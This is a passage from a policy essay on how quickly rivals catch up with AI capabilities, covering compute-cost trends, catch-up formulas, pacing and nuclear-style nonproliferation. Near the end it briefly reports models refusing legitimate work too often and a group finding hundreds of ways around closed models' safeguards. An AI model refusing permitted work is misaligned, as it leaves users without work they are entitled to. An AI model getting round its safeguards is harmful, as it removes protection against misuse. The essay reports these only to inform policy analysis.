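An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose researchers follow ten products for ten years. Rivals copy six of them, after one, one, two, two, three and three years, and never copy the other four. The average lag for the six copied products is two years. Counting the other four as taking at least ten years each raises the average to at least 5.2 years. Including only the copied products would therefore make imitation seem more than twice as fast as it was.

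Adding the missing products would not fully solve the problem, because rivals ignore some products they could easily copy. A gadget that nobody buys will have no imitators, and counting it as impossible to match would make copying seem harder than it is. Researchers would need to know why each product had no imitator, but companies rarely record the projects they decided not to start. The managers' survey avoids some of this problem by letting people answer that timely duplication was impossible, but its questions covered the usual case in each industry, not the hardest.

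Case studies of AI models have the same weakness, because they mostly cover famous models that others went on to match, such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. A capability has no measured lag if its laboratory never announces it or followers see no use for it.

### A starting estimate for AI

Someone with no data on AI could start from the managers' answers for major unpatented products, since AI developers rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents. The answer was a year or less in about 19% of industries, one to three years in 69%, and longer or never in 12%. The lower half of the one-to-three-year range seems more likely for AI, because developers don't need a new factory for each model and competitors entered markets faster as the twentieth century went on. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that the first well-equipped rival will match a major new AI capability one to two years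 after its demonstration, with a fair chance of less than a year.

This starting estimate is weak because it comes from managers' opinions about manufacturing in the 1980s. It also treats the spread between industries as though it were the uncertainty about a single product, and the survey measured how long the work would take, not the time from a demonstration. Most of the AI lags measured so far are shorter, though open-weight developers needed 16 months to match GPT-4. Forecasters should give these direct measurements much more weight. The starting estimate is most useful for a capability unlike any that followers have matched before, such as one that depends on laboratory equipment or on data that only one company holds.

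## Compute costs and formal models of catching up

Managers' estimates show roughly how long copying takes but not why it takes that long. For AI models, part of the reason is cost. A developer that can't afford to train a certain model this year may be able to afford an equally good one next year, and the length of the wait can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper and new ones dearer

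The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls because chips do more computation per dollar and developers find algorithms and data that reduce the computation needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

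Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and the compute they use grows fivefold. Leading developers spend more each year and use the savings to train models that nobody could have trained before.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Chip performance per dollar also grows 1.49-fold a year. Together, these cut the cost of training a model to a fixed capability about 15-fold a year, with a range of threefold to 75-fold. At the central estimate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $7 million a year from now, when a new frontier model would cost $350 million.

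The tenfold figure is uncertain, as Epoch's writer acknowledged, because developers often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the writer combined the results for different scores, and he expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year. An older study had found only a threefold yearly fall for 2012–2023. A commenter thought 60-fold too high but threefold too low, since the older method leaves out distillation and everything else developers do after the first stage of training.

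### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model for the same money.

They illustrate this with three kinds of developer whose budgets stay constant: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a company that spends a good deal on AI without trying to advance the frontier, and a small group such as an academic team. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. Cheaper training later brings that capability within reach of the company, then the academics. By then the large investor has used the lower costs to train a better model. A capability can therefore spread to almost everyone while the large investor stays ahead.

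The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left a richer developer little to gain. The ceiling can also come from what the system is used for. An app that recognizes a fixed set of spoken commands doesn't benefit from a larger vocabulary, and an attacker who only needs to find one common kind of software flaw may not benefit from a better model.

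In other fields a slight edge is worth a lot, because the value lies in beating an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. Pilz and colleagues hope leading developers can use their edge for defence, for example by detecting attacks by weaker models. They doubt this would work everywhere. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

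Pilz and colleagues' weakest assumption is that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 without training it, so the access effect understates how far capabilities spread once a developer releases weights. In a longer version from 2023, they discuss this assumption and two other simplifications. Those two make the leaders look weaker than they are, because the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and can keep some of their efficiency gains secret.

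### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a model costs C to train today, a follower can spend B, and the cost of training an equally good model falls by a factor of k each year. The follower can afford one after

ln(C/B) / ln(k) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenth of the money and k at 15, the wait is 2.30/2.71 years, or about 10 months. The other columns use the ends of the range for k.

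| Follower's budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 15-fold a year | Cost falls 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the cost | 25 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| A thousandth | 75 months | 31 months | 19 months |

Each tenfold cut in the budget adds the same number of months to the wait, so a follower with a thousandth of the money waits three times as long as one with a tenth.

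These waits assume that the follower's budget stays fixed. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, as spending on frontier models does, the follower can afford the capability sooner, and the k in the formula becomes 15 × 3.5, or about 52. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's budget then trails by seven months, or by five to twelve months across the range for k. The best Chinese models also trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch's index up to the end of 2025. The match is partly luck, since the range is wide and budgets differ between companies, but a tenfold difference in spending is enough to explain a lag of that size without any difference in skill.

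The formula's weakest assumption is that one value of k applies to every developer. Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also examines this problem. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Costs may therefore fall more slowly for a developer with a small budget than the table shows.

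k also depends partly on the leaders. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, including data generated by other models. If the leaders stopped producing stronger models, the cost of matching them might fall more slowly.

### Laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered how a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of their models. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead, though catching up by copying or training on outputs would make overtaking easier later. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the leaders. If they all halve the compute they need, the leaders still have ten times as much as the smaller laboratory.

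Scarce compute gives poorer laboratories a reason to be inventive. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method it devised for comparing answers in groups, and a risky new design costs less to try when the training run is small. But richer laboratories can test more ideas, and AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. The transformer came from Google, and the first reasoning models came from OpenAI. Epoch's writer thought the richer laboratories would probably find improvements faster.

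The leaders can use whatever they find in the papers that open developers publish, while followers have to guess at much of what the leaders do. The remaining advantage for followers is distillation, which probably reduces the compute they need several-fold but not tenfold. Epoch AI concluded that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, although another breakthrough like reasoning models could change that.

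Epoch AI also guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much over time, and that this is why the gap in ability has stayed fairly steady. It thought Chinese developers were unlikely to get much closer in the two or three years after April 2026, because American companies were building far larger data centres while export controls limited China's chip supply. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, had said the gap might be widening.

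This explanation rests on little data about total compute budgets. Estimates for individual training runs are more common, and by those estimates the gap has grown somewhat. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Epoch's writer thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, so the model with the most compute was not always the best.

### Several routes at once

A follower may not have to train a comparable model from scratch at all, because it can also steal one, distil one or download one. In Commey's model, a route with a rate of λ per year takes 1/λ years on average, and the average wait until the first of several independent routes succeeds is

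1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years.

With rates of 1 per year for research and 0.5 for theft, the average wait is 1/1.5 years, or 8 months, and closing off theft raises it to 12 months. The same control achieves much less if the follower has a third, faster route. Suppose another developer releases adequate weights after four months on average, which is a rate of 3. With all three routes open, the average wait is 2.7 months, and closing off theft raises it to 3, so the government gains about ten days instead of four months for the same effort.

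The weakest assumption here is that the rates are constant. At a rate of 1 per year, a research team has an 8% chance of succeeding in its first month, and if it has failed for eleven months, it still has only an 8% chance in the twelfth. But research builds on earlier work, and training a large model takes more than a week. A constant rate is more plausible for theft, which could succeed at any time. For research, it makes early success look too likely, and therefore short delays look less dependable than they probably are.

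### When restriction delays defenders more

In these terms, withholding a model delays ordinary defenders more than well-equipped attackers whenever the attackers have the higher total rate. In Commey's main example, attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait an average of 13 months for a substitute, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 17 months. After a year, a defender has a 50% chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 39% for an attacker. If a substitute is equally useful to both, releasing the model at the start would therefore add more to defenders' capability at that point than to these attackers'.

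The result reverses easily, for example when defenders would find a substitute faster than attackers. With a rate of 0.2 a year for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances of still being without a substitute after a year are 82% and 22%, and release helps attackers nearly four times as much. Defenders who are slower than attackers to find a substitute may still gain less from release if the model is much more useful for attack. Casual wrongdoers, who have no other way to get the capability, gain almost the full benefit of a release in either case.

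Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, defence and other factors. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31%, lasting control in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. The share for lasting control rose to 32% when Commey widened the range of each assumption and fell to 8% when he narrowed it. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right.

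### The value of a head start

Early access protects selected defenders only if they put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ, attackers succeed at a rate of λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defender finishes before the attacker when neither has a deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the head start ends. If the defender needs three months on average (μ = 4), the attacker needs six (λ = 2) and the head start is half a year (τ = 0.5), the first part is 67% and the second is 95%, so the defender has a 63% chance of being protected in time.

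Extending this head start indefinitely would raise the chance to only 67%, because the attacker might still come first. If the defender instead worked twice as fast, the chance would rise to 79% with no extra time. In a worse case given by Commey, the defender needs two years on average and the attacker three months, and a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

The formula's greatest weakness as a guide to policy is that it describes one typical defender. Thousands of hospitals and companies have to install a fix, and an attacker may need to find only one that hasn't. Commey also leaves out faulty fixes and the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the model.

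### What a lag shows if the leader slows down

So far the leader has either kept advancing or been a fixed target. Governments considering pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, need to know how it would change the gap. The usual measurements don't show this, because they measure the calendar lag behind a leader running at full speed, not how long catching up would take if the leader stopped.

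In the simplest version of Gan's model, let a be the distance the follower covers each month by its own research and δ the share of the remaining gap it closes by borrowing. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

A hypothetical example shows why the source of followers' progress matters. A leader and two followers each advance one unit a month. Both followers are six units behind the leader, so each has a calendar lag of six months, but the first gets 80% of its progress by borrowing and the second gets 20%.

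| | 80% borrowed | 20% borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag at full speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| If the leader stops | Level after 12 months | Level after 7 months |
| If the leader halves its speed | Never level | Level after 15 months |

Both followers start six months behind, so their lags don't show how each will respond when the leader halves its speed to 0.5 units a month. The first follower gets closer, so it has less to borrow and slows down too. Its gap settles at 2.25 units, where its own research adds 0.2 units a month and borrowing adds 0.3, matching the leader's speed. The second follower's own research adds 0.8 units a month, so it eventually overtakes the leader.

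The leader's lead over the first follower also shrinks, although the follower never catches up. Once the gap has settled, the leader could stop for only about 7 months, instead of 12, before losing its lead.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. Gan's equation supports this only in part. If the leader in the example doubled its speed, the first follower would also speed up, because a wider gap gives it more to borrow, but its lag would grow from six months to 6.75.

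In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese models' ability into domestic ones (compute, talent and data) and ones derived from the United States, such as distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage. They suggest that the more China depends on the American sources, the less a measured lag helps predict what would happen if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and should be easier to stop than the others.

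Their second group differs somewhat from borrowing in Gan's model, though. Smuggled chips and engineers who have returned from California remain useful after American laboratories slow down, but a follower learns less from distilling a leader's model as it approaches that model's level. An estimate of how China would do during an American slowdown would have to separate lasting help from help that shrinks as China catches up.

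### Why the catch-up time shrinks during a pause

Gan's fuller version adds growing compute and AI models that speed up research. The follower again has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. At the same date and level of ability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could therefore cut the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 50% to just under 1% and still stay ahead. This result depends on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a leader with a hundredth of the compute would still work at a tenth of the speed.

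A follower that relies less on borrowing catches up sooner. If Gan keeps the six-month lag but cuts the borrowed share of the follower's progress from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time falls to 7.6 months. With no borrowing, it falls to six months, the same as the lag. If the follower also has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause while their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to pass the leader. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more compute. The visible gap between the two countries' models would stay the same during the pause. Inspectors would have to work faster as the pause went on, which costs more, and in Gan's example the two countries no longer find monitoring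 worth the cost after about 19 months. The 19 months is not a forecast, because Gan chose the values the countries place on winning, surviving and inspecting for illustration.

The weakest assumption is the 12-month catch-up time. No leading country has ever stopped developing AI, so nobody has observed how long a follower would then take to catch up. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which gives a calendar lag of four to eight months. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag implies that the follower borrows 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

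Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lag in months matters less than the difference in compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, so it can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers across the economy. Parrack concludes that pacing looks affordable, though the advantage would weaken if export controls failed during a slowdown. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. If nine American laboratories split their country's compute equally, each would have about as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

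## What the evidence implies for nonproliferation of AI

Governments that don't want to slow the leading AI developers can instead try to stop their technology from spreading. The usual model is nuclear nonproliferation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons 81 years after Hiroshima, but scholars disagree about how much of that success came from controlling technology.

### How governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons

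*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making fissile material as the most difficult step in building a bomb, and most controls focus on it. Governments license exports of enrichment machines, reactor parts and special metals. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the uranium and plutonium at civilian sites to check that none has gone missing.

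Governments also try to make countries want the bomb less. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors in. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Many allies of the United States have another reason not to build their own weapons, because they count on American ones to protect them. If persuasion fails, some governments turn to sabotage, cyberattacks or military strikes. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* discusses these measures as an alternative to arms control as the treaty system deteriorates.

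Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear programmes make a country better able to build weapons, but also make others more likely to detect a weapons programme running alongside.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that only four nuclear-armed states and newly independent South Sudan were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count, nine members had come under suspicion of secret nuclear work, and all but Iraq and Syria had given it up well short of a weapon. The nine apparently exclude North Korea, which had joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

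### Kemp's study of centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Many linked centrifuges repeat the step until the uranium is enriched enough for a bomb. R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls can cover.

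Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The design had stayed the same while ordinary industry improved, so the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. A small secret plant is also very hard to detect. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a much earlier study in which a contractor told American officials that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a covert centrifuge plant, though it would need help to do so quickly.

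The remaining obstacle was knowing how to run a research programme. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that Libya and possibly Iraq had been held back by their own institutions. Most countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp concluded that governments should worry less about technology and more about the threats and desire for status that make leaders want nuclear weapons.

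### Replies to Kemp

Kemp did not propose abolishing controls. Jenkins notes that, by Kemp's own account, controls force a country to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. In this view, controls delay a country's progress, which helps only if diplomats act in the meantime.

At an event hosted by Carnegie (2010), a Washington think tank, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed how countries that want nuclear weapons rarely build them alone and get help from states, firms and smuggling networks. This seems to conflict with Kemp's finding, perhaps because he counted everyone who built centrifuges, including rich industrial countries with no weapons programme. The countries that want a bomb may be poorer, more isolated and in more of a hurry.

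Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a nonproliferation success. His evidence is the network run by A. Q. Khan, who stole European centrifuge plans for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and the European designers had already abandoned that model. Pakistan took six years to finish its version, while countries that developed a simpler machine on their own averaged two. Khan's customers also used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies trace the shipments and, later, saboteurs attack Iran's plant.

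Montgomery's case shows that copying can be slower than independent work, but it doesn't refute Kemp's argument. A country that took the simple route would not have ordered Khan's telltale parts. North Korea made its own centrifuge parts after a few early orders, although its first bomb used plutonium.

The history of weapons projects also suggests that technical difficulty was not decisive. Every dedicated project begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Later projects took longer and failed more often, even though the technology had become easier.

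If motives and institutions did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the spread of AI is harder to limit. Most governments can do without nuclear weapons, but nearly all of them want capable AI, and so do companies and hospitals. A model that finds flaws in software is also useful for writing it, so a government can't offer others the harmless uses in exchange for a promise to give up the dangerous ones.

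### What an AI version has to assume

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known proposal for AI nonproliferation. It compares AI chips to enriched uranium and calls for governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards to stop models from helping attackers. These measures are meant to keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rivalry between great powers, the paper instead proposes a form of deterrence in which each state can sabotage another's bid for dominance.

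Their nonproliferation plan depends on four assumptions:

1. Dangerous models need some scarce input that governments can control.
2. Few enough actors hold that input, or the finished models, for the controls to cover them all.
3. The resulting delay is long enough for defenders to use.
4. The delay falls mainly on the people whom governments want to delay.

### Compute is scarce for training but not for use

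Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips that officials have a chance of tracking them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* but argues that tracking chips doesn't help much against terrorists. She distinguishes controls on the best model at any given time from controls on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Fixed capabilities are harder to control because they keep getting cheaper to develop.

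Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Fortunately, she adds, nuclear technology has not developed this way. Kemp's history suggests that it did to some extent, but over a decade or two. In AI, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, by Epoch's central estimate.

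The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At Epoch's rate, an equally capable model would need 10²⁴ operations after one year and 10²³ after two, which is about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. To keep covering models that pose the same risk, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold each year and supervise many more developers.

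Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that regulators were relying on the size of the first stage of training just as developers were starting to get large gains from reasoning. At the time, many people expected that stage to stop growing, but the compute used for frontier models has kept rising. The weakness is still real, since Moonshot made Kimi K3 much better at hacking by training it further.

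The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This claim is too strong for training, because a tenfold shortage of compute is enough to explain a lag of several months. But it is right for running a trained model, since nobody can keep eight graphics processors from everyone who might misuse them.

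The number of actors also depends on the stage. One company makes EUV machines, and RAND put the American share of AI compute at 77% and China's at 12% in spring 2025. But several developers publish strong open-weight models, and one release is enough to supply everyone. If five developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each had an independent 80% chance of holding it back for a year, the chance that all five would do so is 33%.

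### What defenders can do in a few months

Toner's alternative is to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Her list includes training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these don't use AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made the general case a little earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), where they argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so governments should also reduce the harm that a given level of diffusion would do.

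Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Forecasters can also start the buffer earlier by showing that a capability is coming before anyone demonstrates it. Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. For hacking, the buffer lasted just under seven months, from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the promised release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That is enough time for a company to install software updates, but not for a government to develop a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, or rebuild every hospital's network.

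Even people who accept the idea may start late. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations warned that only months were left to prepare for attacks using AI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their letter, which uses the term "defenders' window" for this period. When the letter came out, more than half the buffer had already passed, and the deadline that Moonshot later set for publishing the weights was ten weeks away.

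Toner acknowledges that her approach could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might also arrive at once, amid economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that gradual adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escape human control.

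### Whom the delay affects

**Rival states.** China has its own laboratories, a large supply of chips and capable spies, so no available control would deny it a capability for long. Chip controls can still limit the scale at which China uses that capability. Lennart Heim, who wrote the RAND commentary, argues that total compute is the more lasting American advantage. He compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can put roughly ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if both countries' best models are equally good. The compute shares in his article imply that the ratio between the United States and China is closer to six. Such a lead brings economic and military advantage, but it gives little reassurance about a single attack, which requires far less compute.

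*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, suggests another way to delay China. If Chinese developers depend on the public outputs of American models, American companies could slow everyone down without a treaty by releasing models more slowly. The essay calls this speculation. Gan's model suggests slower releases would work only if Chinese developers borrow most of their progress.

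A commercial rival that copies a model usually matters for nonproliferation only if it then publishes the weights, because everyone else gets the capability too. Controls on laboratories can therefore also delay criminals. Toner calls chip controls useless for stopping somebody with eight graphics processors in a basement. But if the controls slow the Chinese companies that release models openly, they may delay when that person can download a more capable one. Nobody has measured how long any such delay would be.

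Most criminals can't train or steal a frontier model, so restricted access and safeguards hold them back more than anyone else. The safety group SaferAI compared an open model, GLM-5.2, with a closed one, Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking test. Another group found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers can at least repair a closed model.

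Restricted access also holds back ordinary defenders, who often have no more ways to get a capability than casual criminals do. Commey proposes that anyone reviewing a release should estimate, separately for each group, how long the group would take to find a substitute and how much the model would add to what the group can already do. Reviewers should also count the people who could do something harmful only because of the release.

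### Resilience and the case for open weights

Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. They would accept modest measures, such as testing before release, if these gave defenders more time. They object to lasting control because it would require licences for capable models, limits on open weights and perhaps restrictions on where researchers may work. Governments would then need similar powers over the next technology with dangerous uses. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though it had a physical material, uranium, to control.

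They also call nonproliferation brittle because, if it is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could spread all the capabilities it had contained before society has prepared for them. Resilience means improving a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, including by paying people to report software flaws, testing the defences of schools and power grids, and controlling the materials needed for a biological attack. These measures work whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese model or no model at all.

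Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is in software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders probably gained more from these tools than attackers did, because defenders had better access to their own systems. The precedent covers only part of the problem, though, because models like Kimi K3.1 Pro can also plan and carry out a whole attack on a small network. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the arrival of internet worms badly upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

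Resilience also needs many more people to act than restrictions do. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but it can't make thousands of hospitals secure that way. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at such work and think this partly explains why restrictions look attractive. They say it should get better at ordinary policymaking, which may take longer than the few months they expect controls to provide.

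Defenders of open weights also point to benefits that a comparison of attack and defence can miss. Users can inspect an open model, adapt it, keep their data private and keep using it if the developer raises prices or closes their account. The US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s supports their case. Officials argued that encryption would help criminals, limited its export and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. They later gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

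The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that AI defence will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than like a nonproliferation regime. This is persuasive for capabilities that defenders can counter within months, but less so for biological weapons, where a single success could kill a great many people and a late vaccine would not undo the harm.

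Toner suspects that the two camps often disagree less than they seem to. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want delays of a year or two, protection against theft and time for defenders to prepare, all of which she would support. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, do want lasting denial. Given how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper, the evidence supports the more limited goals.

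### Which route each instrument closes

Each instrument closes one or two of the routes by which a follower can get a capability and leaves the others open.

| Instrument | Route it narrows | Main routes left open | Followers it delays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Training a comparable model | Download, theft, distillation, rented chips | Laboratories in rival states |
| Weight security | Theft of a finished model | Research, distillation, download of another model | Capable thieves and anyone they would supply |
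| Limits on distillation | Training on the leader's outputs | Research, paid experts, open-weight teachers | Laboratories short of compute |
| Restricted release | Buying access | Theft, research, open weights | Criminals and ordinary defenders |
| Restraint by open-weight developers | Download | Any developer that does not take part | Criminals and small organizations |
| Withholding a demonstration | Learning that the goal is within reach | Independent discovery, talk among staff | Laboratories that doubted the goal |

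Chip controls have held back Chinese chipmakers far more than model developers, so they make the most sense as a limit on how many large models a country can train and run.

Securing model weights is valuable even though capabilities can still spread by every other route, because one theft could end the adaptation buffer at once if the thief published the weights. It is also unusual in placing almost no burden on ordinary users, unlike safeguards that interrupt legitimate work.

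The formula for a follower with a limited budget gives a rough estimate of how long stopping distillation would delay it. If distillation reduces the compute the follower needs fourfold, and the follower's budget grows as fast as the leaders' spending, losing distillation would add ln(4)/ln(52) ≈ 0.35 years, or about four months, to its wait. This is probably an overestimate, because the follower has substitutes for distillation from the leaders.

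Restricting a model can also hinder its legitimate users. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. That week, Anthropic was loosening its own restrictions after complaints that its models refused too much, and it expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Developers who compete for customers will find it hard to keep strict safeguards for long.

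### Announcing a discovery while withholding the method

A developer can also keep quiet about a capability. If followers mainly lack confidence that it is possible, as Google and DeepMind did before GPT-3, hiding the capability should delay them more than hiding the method would. The delay can last only until someone else makes the same discovery, which Cottier guessed would have taken about six months for GPT-3.

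Anthropic and OpenAI tried something in between in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had reported such discoveries, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

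Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The NSA had not named the affected systems either, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

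A rival can still learn that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in one company's software. It can also learn that they don't affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers, so it can concentrate on older methods. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third with equally strong models could too. The companies withheld the dates, which at least makes it harder to work out how strong a model the search requires.

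Complete silence would have revealed less, but everyone else would have had no reason to replace the weak systems. When millions of organizations use something with a flaw, defenders have to know that the danger exists, even if they don't know the details. But partial disclosure also led to a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

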